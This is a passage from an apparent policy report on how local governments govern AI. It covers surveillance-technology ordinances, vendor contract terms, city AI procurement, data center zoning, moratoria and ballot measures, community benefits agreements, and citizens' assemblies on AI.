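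Pflugerville soon had to apply its new law. On November 10 the council voted 4–1 to give initial approval to a deal worth roughly $13,000 a year with TrapWire, a surveillance technology company. Petrovich's *Pflugerville Advances $13K TrapWire Deal* reports that the city had tested the product on a school threat days before. The member who voted no argued that the deal undercut the protections the council had just adopted. The vote came during the 90 days the city had to set up its resident commission. Many councils would never see so small a contract, so the review at least produced a public argument and a recorded dissent. But a trial before the vote makes refusal harder, because members must take away something the police have already used.

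After approval, Austin's resolution requires the city to copy the relevant parts of the use policy into the contract, so that the vendor has to follow them too. Both Texas cities must report every year. Pflugerville's report will identify high-risk technology, its uses and the safeguards, and a public webpage will carry the same information. Austin's city manager must present a report at a public meeting, summarizing serious violations and the city's response. The report has to cover only technology that the council approved in the previous fiscal year. Read literally, this rule would drop a camera system from the report after one year.

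The last step is ending the use of a tool. Austin's departments must list the surveillance tools they already have and get rid of any that do not comply. Pflugerville's staff must send existing high-risk software to the council. In some cities, voters have taken part in this step. League City, Texas, put its Flock license plate cameras to an advisory vote in November 2026, and the council promised beforehand to disable them within 72 hours if a majority voted against them, according to Houston Public Media's *League City to disable Flock cameras if voters reject them in November* (2026). In Conroe, residents petitioned for an ordinance. They needed 1,031 valid signatures and got 1,251, which forced the city to adopt the ordinance or call an election, now set for May 1, 2027. An organiser told FOX 26 Houston's *Conroe voters to decide fate of Flock license plate cameras* (2026) that they drafted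 it broadly so that the city could not replace Flock with a rival. Mayor Duke Coon had concerns about that breadth and urged residents to read all 14 pages.

### What a contract can settle

A city's ordinance is most reliably binding on its own staff. A vendor in another state may dispute whether the ordinance applies to its servers, and the city's own state legislature can override it. If the city puts its requirements in a contract, the vendor has agreed to them and the city can sue if the vendor breaks them. The city is also acting as a customer, and state limits on local AI rules usually don't restrict the terms on which a city buys.

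Four terms matter most for advanced AI. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees who had met the problems in the last column:

| Term | What the contract should require | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training on city data | The vendor uses the data only to serve the city and binds its own suppliers to the same rule | Some vendors would not let cities keep their data out of AI training |
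| Notice of changes | The vendor gives written notice before it changes the model or adds an AI feature, and the city may decline | Some vendors would not let cities opt out of new AI features |
| Right to test | The city or its auditor can test the system before signing and during use, and can see the logs | One city had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor shared none |
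| Exit | The vendor refunds unused fees, returns and deletes the data, and removes its equipment | Some cities struggled to break ties with a vendor |

Notice of changes is the hardest of these to get. A small software company that rents its model from a developer cannot promise to keep an old version running, but it can promise to pass on the developer's warnings, rerun agreed tests on the new version, and let the town end the contract without penalty if the results are worse. The town needs its own test questions for this, such as 200 real inquiries from residents with the correct answers.

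Pflugerville needed the right to see logs, because its settings forbade the sharing and only the search records revealed that it had happened anyway. Exit terms decide who pays when a public body cancels a contract. The Bandera Bulletin's *Council terminates Flock contract in 3-2 vote* (2026) reports that the council in Bandera, Texas, voted 3–2 in May to cancel its Flock contract, and that the interim city administrator then told the room the city had already paid the $17,000 invoice in March.

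Cities can start from a standard contract addendum published by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. It requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the city a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them. Vendors can still refuse the terms, and a small town has little bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others.

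### How seven cities bought AI

Johnson and colleagues studied how these purchases happen in practice by interviewing 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, and the researchers checked the accounts against purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies where they could get them. Most of the interviewees worked in technology or innovation departments. Ten came from cities with more than 500,000 residents and three from cities with fewer than 200,000.

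In a formal purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, a committee of staff scores the vendors' answers, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. Some cities then take every contract to the council, while others take none. Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI that cities acquire does not go through this process. Employees buy it with a purchasing card, use a free version, accept it as a gift, or join a contract that another government has signed.

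Spending limits explain much of this. If departments may spend up to $50,000 a year without a formal purchase, an AI assistant at $30 a month for each of 100 employees costs $36,000 a year, so nobody outside the department has to review it. One procurement director explained that cities set such limits to sort risk by dollar value. That works for office chairs but not for a free transcription tool. In one city, an employee used one that lacked a proper way for people to consent to the collection of their data.

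Even when staff review a product, they tend to treat it like any other software. They check whether it is secure and works with existing systems, and assume that it does what its makers programmed it to do. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false answers. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for accuracy figures but did not know which figures were good enough. Cities usually have to sign a contract before they can use the product, and several employees regretted terms they had accepted before problems appeared.

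Authority within city government mattered as much as expertise. In one city with a mandatory AI review, a technology director refused a purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance data was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed the city's standards. Three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing practices for AI, and three had set up an AI review separate from ordinary purchasing. A separate review can catch free tools if employees report them.

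The study's sample leans toward large cities with staff to spare for the subject, and the researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals from them. They spoke to no vendors or residents, and they did not count purchases, so "most" is based on what the interviewees described. Small towns probably review less than these cities did. The interviews took place before many of today's AI agents existed, and officials who could not judge a chatbot's error rate will find it even harder to judge an agent that acts on its own.

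### AI inside software the city already has

AI features most easily avoid review when they are added in an update to a product already under contract. Six of the 19 interviewees described trouble switching off AI features in software that their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video meeting service, because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. It could do this because a city can replace a meeting service in a few weeks, whereas replacing its email and document software could take years.

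In April 2026, Portland, Oregon, approved Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel, for city staff but excluded the police. In October the newspaper Street Roots reported that the police bureau planned to use it anyway. Council President Jamie Dunphy then proposed a moratorium of about a year on new AI software, according to OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026). The moratorium would also stop the city from renewing AI pilots unless the council granted an exemption, though low-risk tools such as email sorting could continue. The council scheduled a discussion for December 2.

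Dunphy argues that Portland holds a great deal of information about residents' lives and lacks the means to protect it. He doubts that all departments apply the existing rules consistently. According to the City of Portland, the council created a data and privacy office in 2025, partly to strengthen the city's control over its contracts. The office still has no director, and Dunphy wants a year to get it working and write a framework.

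Opponents reply that Portland already reviews its uses of AI. In a letter to the council, *Opposition to Proposed Chapter 34.20*, Owendoff (2026) describes an AI Review Team that has worked since February and includes staff from the technology, equity, auditor's and city attorney's offices. The team rates each proposed use by risk, and a steering committee of executives has reviewed the riskiest since December 2025. Owendoff fears the proposal would endanger a pilot that checks simple building plans and a system that shortens waits on the non-emergency line. He proposes writing the existing rules into the city code, auditing each bureau and giving the privacy officer a vote on the steering committee.

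Both sides can use the police plans as evidence. Owendoff cites the Street Roots finding that police and technology staff held at least eight meetings about a use the city had forbidden. To Dunphy, this shows that rules are weak without enforcement. But meeting to evaluate a tool is different from using it, and a moratorium would be one more rule for the same departments to follow. Its main advantage is that, by Owendoff's account, it covers free software agreements, upgrades and contract renewals, through which AI usually avoids review. He objects to this breadth because each exemption would need a council vote. A permanent rule could cover the same cases with less disruption if it sent new AI features in existing software to the review team and only the high-risk ones to the council. Portland will need to fill the director's post under either a moratorium or a permanent rule.

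### Whether review changes the outcome

Councils that debated license plate readers in 2026 reached very different decisions. Santa Barbara, California, had ended its Flock contract and was considering Verkada as a replacement. Dozens of residents spoke against it and none in favor, although nobody had documented misuse by the local police. The council voted 5–2 to go without cameras until the public had reviewed the city's policy, which could take a year or more, according to the Santa Barbara Independent.

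San Jose kept all 474 of its license plate cameras but tightened the rules for using them. The council cut the time the city keeps data from one year to 30 days. It also banned cameras outside places of worship, consulates, abortion clinics and clinics that offer gender-affirming care, and required outside police to give a case number for each search, according to myMotherLode's *San Jose restricts use of license plate readers*. Civil liberties groups suing the city wanted police to need a warrant for every search, but the council did not require one. One council member said he would end the contract that day if he had the votes.

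According to WRVO's *Syracuse Common Council approves installation sites for seven license-plate readers* (2026), the council in Syracuse, New York, replaced Flock with Axon as its license-plate reader vendor in February over privacy concerns, then voted 6–3 on November 23 to approve seven new camera sites. Police had promised to audit searches every three months and now offered to do so monthly. The council had a second vote only because the sites were on state-controlled land.

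Public opposition did not always succeed. In April the council of Kyle, Texas, voted 6–1 to seek a state grant of up to $381,200 for its cameras, although most residents who spoke objected, according to the Texas Observer's *As License Plate Readers Expand in Texas, Privacy Advocates Are Fighting Back*. KERA News' *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras* (2026) reported that all but three Dallas council members opposed a proposal to stop funding Flock, but that the city was about to lose 321 of its cameras anyway because the governor had paused state funding for them. That is more than 11 times as many cameras as Pflugerville's council removed by ending its contract.

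These cases do not prove that approval ordinances cause refusals. Pflugerville dropped Flock before it had the SAFE Act, and FOX 7 Austin's *Liberty Hill City Council votes to end Flock contract* describes a 7–0 vote in that nearby city after residents complained at an ordinary meeting. Public anger and a contract up for renewal can be enough to end a city's use of a tool. An ordinance probably matters more when nobody is angry yet, since it requires a vote on the tool before residents have heard of it.

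Older ordinances have had mixed results. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and found that staff sometimes failed to recognise that the technology under review relied on algorithms. The public could then comment on a camera without learning about the software that interpreted its pictures. San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave staff one year to take every existing surveillance tool through community meetings, a use policy, an impact report and a resident privacy board. This was far too little time, and the council extended the deadline in 2023 and amended the ordinance in 2024. In 2023 it also approved streetlights with cameras and plate readers against the privacy board's advice.

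Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has the longest record. The city set it up in 2016 after a fight over a planned surveillance center, and a 2018 ordinance requires departments to bring it their proposals before the council votes. Residents with technical and legal knowledge have questioned the police in public there for a decade, and in early 2021 Oakland banned predictive policing software. But the commission's advice does not bind the council, which in December 2025 approved a Flock contract of about $2.25 million that the commission had declined to support. The protection Pandey and Saxena saw in the ordinance is a right for residents to see the documents and be heard before the council decides.

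Amsterdam went further than most cities in testing an AI system before adopting it. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation for errors or fraud. The developers left out nationality and gender, tested the model for bias, and adjusted the training data when the model wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality. The city also consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. The council opposed the project because it objected to using an algorithm to look for suspects among people who ask for help.

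The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding problems more reliably. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. The city dropped the model that November. Officials deserve credit for measuring the results and acting on them, but they acted on error rates, which would have been different with a better model. The Participation Council's objection applied even to an accurate model. If the council had held a veto, about 1,600 applicants would not have been assessed by a flawed model, but the city would not have learned how the model behaved in practice.

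## Local votes and permits for AI data centers

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to an AI system but not stop it. Many American communities can refuse a data center outright, because it needs local land. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, reviews 42 local actions on data centers in 24 states. Of these, 33 date from 2026 and one from before 2024.

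### How a data center gets approved

Companies that want to build data centers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before talks begin, so residents may first hear of a project when it appears on a public agenda.

Whether a data center needs a local vote usually depends on zoning, since a company needs none where the local code already allows data centers. A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Many codes do not mention data centers, so an official must decide whether they fit an existing category. Of the 42 local actions, 23 were zoning ordinances. These ordinances typically classify data centers as industrial and require a special permit, which means a public hearing before the planning commission or council.

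In Hermantown, Minnesota, near Duluth, protests twice delayed a council vote on a Google data center that would need about 500 megawatts. During the delays, Google cut the project from four buildings to three, limited their height to 33 feet, agreed to monitor neighbors' wells and withdrew a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks. The council then approved the permit unanimously on October 30, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. Opponents have filed three lawsuits over the zoning process, the ownership of the land and the environmental review.

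Utilities and state regulators decide on a data center's power supply, but a city that runs its own waterworks also has to agree to supply water. Wilmington, Ohio, has considered a 20-year agreement that would reserve 613,500 gallons a day for an Amazon campus, nearly all of it for cooling. Amazon would pay up to $39.5 million for pipes, roads and a water tower. Todd Barstow, who lives near the site, asked what would happen if the work cost more than that. Under the draft, the parties could scale back the work, look for other funding or pause, according to WCPO's *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*.

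Local governments often offer a tax deal as well. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will return 70% of a data center's property taxes for 20 years, a refund the Federation of American Scientists estimates at about $529 million. The company will pay $18 million into a community fund, or about 3 cents for each dollar it gets back.

Residents can speak at hearings, press for a moratorium, sue, or petition for a referendum. Petitions often fail on procedural grounds. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters there could not overturn a data center's tax incentives. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a roughly 2,600-acre data center zone collected 21,029 valid signatures, over 5,000 more than they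 needed. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked the vote, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums.

### Moratoria

A moratorium stops approvals for a few months or a year while a town writes rules. Moratoriums made up 14 of the 42 actions that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, nearly always because the zoning code did not yet cover data centers. A moratorium helps only if the town uses the time to work on those rules. Fort Worth, Texas, had a commission study power, water and neighborhoods for months, and the commission made 19 recommendations, including noise limits and cooling systems that do not evaporate water. Neighboring Denton approved a 90-day moratorium, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Tulsa, Oklahoma, needed more time and extended its moratorium to March 31, 2027, as KJRH's *Council extends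 data center moratorium* reported.

A moratorium's start date matters as much as its length. In Aurora, Colorado, the council rejected a six-month moratorium in August 2026 and an indefinite one in October, then unanimously passed one on November 23. That evening Vantage Data Centers abandoned its 500-megawatt Trident project, which residents had fought for months. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with," Mayor Mike Coffman told them, according to CBS News' *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium*. Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet hours before the moratorium took effect, as OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* reported. The six-month moratorium that the council rejected in August would still have been in effect when Microsoft applied.

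States can also pause data center permits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause in July 2026. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide pause, and opponents of data centers there turned to local ballots instead.

### The vote of November 3, 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections, and in 40 of them they chose the side that wanted limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a new review requirement for large developments. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the results for the election site Ballotpedia:

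| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned some, usually large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Adopted zoning where there was none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Required financial guarantees for tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
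| Refused to rezone land | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Refused to open a site or endorse deal terms | 2 | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio |
| Gave advice against data centers | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Mother Jones reported that voters had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones, and that 77% of voters had rejected them. The margin is large, but the claim about bans and halts is overstated because nine of the 40 results were only advisory, including every measure in Illinois. In Joliet, where nearly 80% voted for restrictions, the council may still approve a data center.

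Many of the partial bans cap electrical demand, most often at 25 megawatts. According to the National Law Review, this threshold separates what the public thinks of as a normal data center from the giant campuses built for AI. Critics say the cap is hard to measure and relies on outdated figures for the average center. A cap also needs a clear rule for companies that build several smaller centers side by side.

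Other measures give voters a say on particular projects. Janesville now requires residents' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Grove City requires a vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

A new ban may not stop a project already under way, because the company may have a vested right to finish it under the old rules. States differ on when this right begins. In some, a complete application is enough, but many others require a valid permit and substantial spending or construction based on that permit. Vested rights protect a family with a half-built house as well as a company like Microsoft. They also reward companies that file early, and they can make existing sites more valuable, since a ban keeps out competitors. The National Law Review advised developers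 to check the approval date and appeal period of every pending project.

### Minneapolis

A majority of the Minneapolis council agreed on rules for data centers, but the city ended up without any. The council approved a moratorium in June 2026, with an exception for downtown (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council*). It was due to end on November 21.

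On November 12 the Minneapolis City Council rejected a full ban, 6–7, and then passed a compromise, 7–6. The ordinance allowed data centers only in existing downtown buildings, and not as a building's main use. It capped them at 150,000 square feet if they ran on renewable energy and 50,000 if they did not, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves regulations for data centers*. It also required companies to disclose their energy and water use. The council could not limit that use because Minnesota cities lack the power to do so, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis set to pass sweeping data center regulations*.

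Mayor Jacob Frey had been ready to sign the staff's version, but he vetoed the amended ordinance on November 19 because a late amendment required the council to approve each data center separately. He called the result "a de facto ban" and warned of arbitrary decisions, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). He also wanted the tax revenue. About 30% of downtown is empty, and the head of the Downtown Council, a business group, credited an AI data center with raising the price of one building there to $235 million, about eight times its previous value, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor*.

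The next day, the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine required (FOX 9, *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*). An override on driverless taxis had failed by the same margin five weeks earlier. The moratorium had covered the neighborhoods outside downtown, and council member Jason Chavez said, "It is going to be open season everywhere else" (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes*, 2026). The moratorium ended on schedule with no new rules in place (McBride, *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails*, 2026). The planning commission will hold a hearing on new rules on December 14, and the council plans to vote on December 17, nearly four weeks after the moratorium ended.

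The disputed amendment raised a choice between fixed rules and separate approval for each project. Fixed rules tell every company in advance what it may build, and they are easier to defend in court. Separate approval lets a council bargain, as Hermantown's did when Google gave up its tax breaks. Seven Minneapolis council members wanted that power, but without the nine votes to override a veto, they needed a version the mayor would sign before the moratorium ran out.

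### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a builder promises a community specific benefits, usually in return for its support. Traditionally, a coalition of neighborhood groups signed it and could sue if the builder broke its word. With data centers, the city or county usually signs instead. The Federation of American Scientists obtained nine such agreements through public records requests and compared them with one that was already public, from Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Most of the nine have names such as "development agreement".

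A signed contract is safer for a community than a developer's promise. Informal donations from developers are not always legally enforceable, Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center told Spotlight PA (2026). Anti-bribery laws also make it hard for officials to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approval, Spotlight PA explained. But officials can bind a company to provide benefits that address the harm its project may cause, such as payments for extra emergency services.

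Lancaster's agreement covers three buildings on two campuses, with the cloud company CoreWeave as the first tenant. The parties are the city and three property companies. The City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), in the text that went to the council that November, contains these main terms:

| Subject | What the owners promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million to a community foundation and $10 million to a city clean energy fund, backed by a bank's letter of credit | All of it depends on the two buildings of the east campus |
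| Electricity | Entirely from clean sources, or payments of up to $10 million for falling short | Certificates from anywhere in the United States count, and one ten-year contract satisfies the term for all 20 years |
| Water | No more than 20,000 gallons a day of city water at each campus | None stated |
| Noise | No louder at nearby homes and parks than before construction | After a complaint, the city may demand a new test only once every two years |
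| Jobs | "Good faith efforts" to hire local residents | No required number |

The water limit is the strongest term because a meter can check it. The limit is about a thirtieth of the cooling water that Wilmington would reserve for Amazon. The payments are also secure, because if the owners do not pay, the city can collect from the bank without proving its case in court. For other breaches, the city must give the owners time to fix the problem and can then ask a judge to order them to comply.

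Residents cannot enforce the agreement, because it allows only the parties to do so. If a future council did not want to act on a noise complaint, a neighbor could not use the agreement to make it act. The owners also have almost no duties until they hold every final permit and have closed a construction loan, except to provide $250,000 for planning how to spend the money.

Lancaster negotiated from a weak position. In February 2025 its zoning officer had advised the developers that the code already permitted data centers on both sites, and they had bought the land and begun demolition. The city was about to adopt stricter zoning but agreed to exempt the project if the owners filed plans for the west campus within two years. In effect, the city gave up some of its power to change the rules in return for money and limits it could enforce.

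Frederick County made a similar trade for more money. Its developer offered more than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects, and in return the county would freeze its zoning rules for the project during construction. Any later county action that restricted the project would count as a breach of contract. Developers have begun to raise their offers as opposition grows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*. A town's bargaining power therefore comes from its ability to refuse or delay, and is greatest before the first approval. One official told the Federation of American Scientists that a community should decide whether, where and on what conditions it wants data centers before meeting a developer.

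Greg LeRoy, whose organisation Good Jobs First co-published the first manual on community benefits agreements, worries that developers will use them to make bad deals look good. In *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (2026), he notes that states lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar in tax breaks they give data centers. Lancaster's agreement contains no tax break, which makes it a better bargain than its $20 million suggests. The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* prefers legislation because an agreement covers only one project. An ordinance also comes with a public comment period, while officials can negotiate a contract in private. Local governments can use both, with an ordinance setting a minimum for every project and a contract adding terms for a particular site.

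### Whether control of sites gives control of AI

A cap of 25 megawatts keeps out the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for computing. A company would need about 38 centers at the cap to match it, and somewhat more in practice because caps usually count power for cooling too. But at roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a center under the cap could run about 12,000 AI chips. The cap restricts where companies can put their largest sites but barely affects which AI products the town's residents can use.

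Local refusals could still slow AI if there were enough of them. American data centers have 58 to 64 gigawatts of capacity and could reach 194 gigawatts by 2035, according to the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*. That would mean adding about 15 gigawatts a year. Losing Aurora's Trident project removes about 12 days of that growth, unless Vantage builds the same capacity elsewhere. Opponents would have to stop about 30 projects of that size every year, with no replacements, to prevent all of the growth.

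Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If local refusals cut those sales by a tenth worldwide and growth continued at the same rate, sales would reach any given level about six weeks later than otherwise. If refusals cut sales by half, the delay would be nine months. Growth itself might slow, however, if sites with enough electricity became the main shortage. Each refusal would then set the industry back more, and companies that already have sites would gain an advantage over newcomers.

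For now, refusals probably move data centers more than they prevent them. Aurora's moratorium does this by design, since it covers the city's south and west but leaves empty land in the east open to data centers. A company that one town rejects can also look for another town that wants the tax revenue. Tara Miller, who campaigned for stricter oversight in Aurora, complained that working "city by city, plot of land by plot of land" was failing.

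Moving a data center helps the people who would have lived beside it, since noise and water use are mostly local. It does not fully protect them from higher electricity prices, because power markets cover whole regions, and a town that refuses every data center can still pay part of the cost of supplying those built elsewhere. LeRoy cites a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that consumers in the largest American market, which spans 13 states, paid $4.2 billion more in 2024 for power plants and lines that data centers needed.

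Many residents object to AI itself as well as to the data center. In a CBS News exit poll in November 2026, most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data center in their community. Permit hearings don't consider objections to AI itself. After Hermantown approved Google's project, a council member said the decision was "not about AI" but about a land use application.

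No American town or county is known to have set a condition on what a data center computes. The Federation of American Scientists sorted the terms of the ten agreements it reviewed into 15 topics, from taxes and water to lighting and foreclosure, and none concerns the models that the computers train or run. The November 3 measures limit the size, location or approval of data centers, not what they compute. St. Louis comes closest to dealing with AI's effects. Its agreement for a 120-megawatt center creates a fund of about $15.75 million that can pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to STL.News' *Armory Data Center Deal Advances in St. Louis* (2026). The agreement still lets the center run whatever its customers choose.

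Even legal ownership of a data center's computers does not necessarily give a city a say in their use. Warrenton, Missouri, a city of 8,429 people at the last census, has a tax arrangement under which it takes title to a data center's equipment and leases it back to the developer, exempting the equipment from property tax. The city will issue $85 billion in bonds for the purpose. The Federation of American Scientists lists no term that gives the city a say in how the equipment is used.

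A town would find it hard to write a permit condition limiting what a data center computes. American courts require a condition on a building permit to address harm that the project causes, and the effects of a model used worldwide are difficult to trace to one building. A contract can go further, because a developer may agree to any lawful term. But in Lancaster the owners who signed are landlords, CoreWeave rents from them, and CoreWeave's customers decide what to compute. The limit would have to bind all of them, and the city would need a way to check that they complied. El Paso's agreement with its developer allows the city one escorted inspection a year, which would reveal nothing about the software. A customer could also move forbidden work to a data center in another state without moving any equipment.

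A requirement to name the tenants would be easier to enforce. The owners of Lancaster's data centers already have to report to the council every April on their electricity, and a city could ask them to list the companies that rent the computers in the same report. Residents would then at least know which AI developers to approach.

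## Citizens' panels and assemblies on AI

Unlike a permit hearing, a citizens' panel can consider residents' objections to AI itself. Such a panel is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers often call a larger panel a citizens' assembly, or a civic assembly in the United States.

The best documented local panel on AI met in March 2025 in Liverpool City Region, an area of six local authorities in northwest England. Its independent evaluators, Beckett and Fryer-Smith, followed it from planning to the launch of its results and reported on it in *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (2025).

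### Setting the question

A panel's conveners normally write its question, and the wording can rule out some answers. In Liverpool the conveners were a regional health service program, the combined authority (the regional government under an elected mayor) and a University of Liverpool research group. They asked what "trustworthy and beneficial" data and AI innovation would look like for the region. This question allowed members to attach conditions to innovation but gave them no obvious way to ask for less of it. Some people the organisers consulted had feared that residents would propose a return to decisions made only by humans. Beckett and Fryer-Smith report that the speakers' positive attitude on the first day prevented this.

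Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked the more open question of how its government should use AI. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to put this question to an assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). One assembly member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators were dismissive when people raised the environmental effects of data centers, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported. The final recommendations touched on environmental impacts, but she had wanted more time for them.

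The most thorough remedy is to let residents choose the topic. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, with about 80,000 people, has done this since 2019. A standing council of 24 residents, chosen by lot to serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects that separate panels discuss. The first subject was nursing care. A cheaper remedy is to include the option of refusal in the question, so that members consider whether the authority should use a tool before they discuss how.

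### Drawing the members

A panel is too small to measure opinion. If a town drew 50 residents purely at random and all of them came, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the two 0.5s stand for an evenly split town, where the margin is widest. If 60% of the panel voted to ban a tool, support in the town could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Members also vote after hearing days of evidence that their neighbors have not heard, so the vote shows what a varied group of residents concludes after study. A host who also wants to know current public opinion needs a survey. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a project in French-speaking Switzerland that used a panel of 40 people and a survey of 734. A random sample of 734 has a margin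 of under 4 points.

Few people accept an invitation to take part. The Liverpool organisers wrote to 21,000 households and got 523 replies, or 2.5%. Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote to 15,000 households in September 2026 for an assembly on surveillance technology and got replies from about 3%, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Selects 40 Residents for Surveillance Tech Assembly Through Lottery* (2026).

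Low acceptance skews a panel because some groups accept invitations more often than others. Suppose a town invites 10,000 residents, 30% of whom have a degree, and 4% of the graduates accept but only 2% of the others do. The volunteers are then 120 graduates and 140 others, so 46% are graduates. A simple random draw of 50 volunteers would seat about 23 graduates, but a panel that matched the town would have 15. To balance the panel, organisers draw 15 graduates and 35 others, which gives each graduate a one in eight chance of a seat and each of the others a one in four chance.

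Balancing corrects only for traits that organisers ask about. If half the town distrusts the council, and those people reply a third as often as the rest, three-quarters of the pool will trust the council, and so will about three-quarters of the panel, however well it matches the town on age and education. Organisers can ask about attitudes too, but they still need volunteers for each group. The Liverpool team set a target for people who had never heard of AI, but only five replied, and four of them later declined.

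The team also tested sending reminder postcards to 7,000 of the households, in poorer areas. The postcards brought in about 35 extra replies at £76 each, compared with £22 for each reply to a letter, and the people who answered them were no more varied than the rest. Cambridge's staff instead knocked on doors in the neighborhoods with the most gun violence, and 15% of the group they ended up with had experienced gun violence themselves.

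Cambridge also combined balanced selection with a public lottery. Staff generated nearly a thousand random lists of 40 applicants, each meant to match the city on age, gender, education, housing, neighborhood and experience of gun violence. The mayor then spun bingo cages to pick one list. Staff could shape the targets but could not favor a particular applicant.

### Paying them

Payment brings in people who could not otherwise give up the time. Snohomish County's assembly paid each member $500 for three weekends and provided childcare. KNKX counted 29 members, which makes $14,500 in all. The members put in more than 1,000 hours between them, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, so they earned less than $15 an hour, below Washington State's minimum wage. (New America, a think tank, gives the number of members as 40, which was the original plan. At that size the rate would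 be nearer $20.)

The Liverpool organisers also paid members and offered letters to employers, because the sessions fell on Thursdays and Fridays. Their mailing alone cost about £13,400, or £227 for each of the 59 participants. At similar rates, a town that wrote to 15,000 households and paid 40 members $500 each would spend roughly $30,000 before hiring facilitators.

### Hearing evidence and deliberating

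Most members know little about AI at the start, so the experts who teach them have great influence. On the first day in Liverpool, the three conveners presented their own work with data and AI. The organisers had planned the second day to balance the first, but the outside consultancy that ran it asked half the tables to discuss harms and the other half benefits. The full group did not hear a presentation on risks until the third day.

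The evaluators asked members to rate AI's likely effect on society from 0 to 10, before and after:

| Rating | British public, 2023 | Members before | Members after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (negative) | 14% | 1 of 36 | 3 of 45 |
| 4 to 7 | 58% | 25 of 36 | 14 of 45 |
| 8 to 10 (positive) | 25% | 10 of 36 | 28 of 45 |

The share of strong optimists rose from 28% to 62%. Part of the rise may be due to learning, since members said they had not known how the health service already used AI. But one member told the evaluators on the first day that the speakers seemed to be trying to convince them, and at least one facilitator encouraged a table to be positive. *From the people, for the community* (Rempel, 2025), written by the panel's organiser, lists a positive bias in the materials among the project's problems. Of the 52 members who answered a survey, 50 agreed that the information was fair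 and balanced. This is weak evidence of balance, because people new to a subject cannot easily tell which arguments they have not heard.

The usual safeguards against imbalance are an advisory group that includes critics, speakers from opposing sides on the same day, and a right for members to call witnesses. Liverpool's experience supports introducing them early. Evaluators there spotted the imbalance after two days and the organisers responded, but many members had already formed their views. A host with more money could run two panels and reverse the order of the evidence for one. If both reached similar conclusions, the order would be less likely to explain them.

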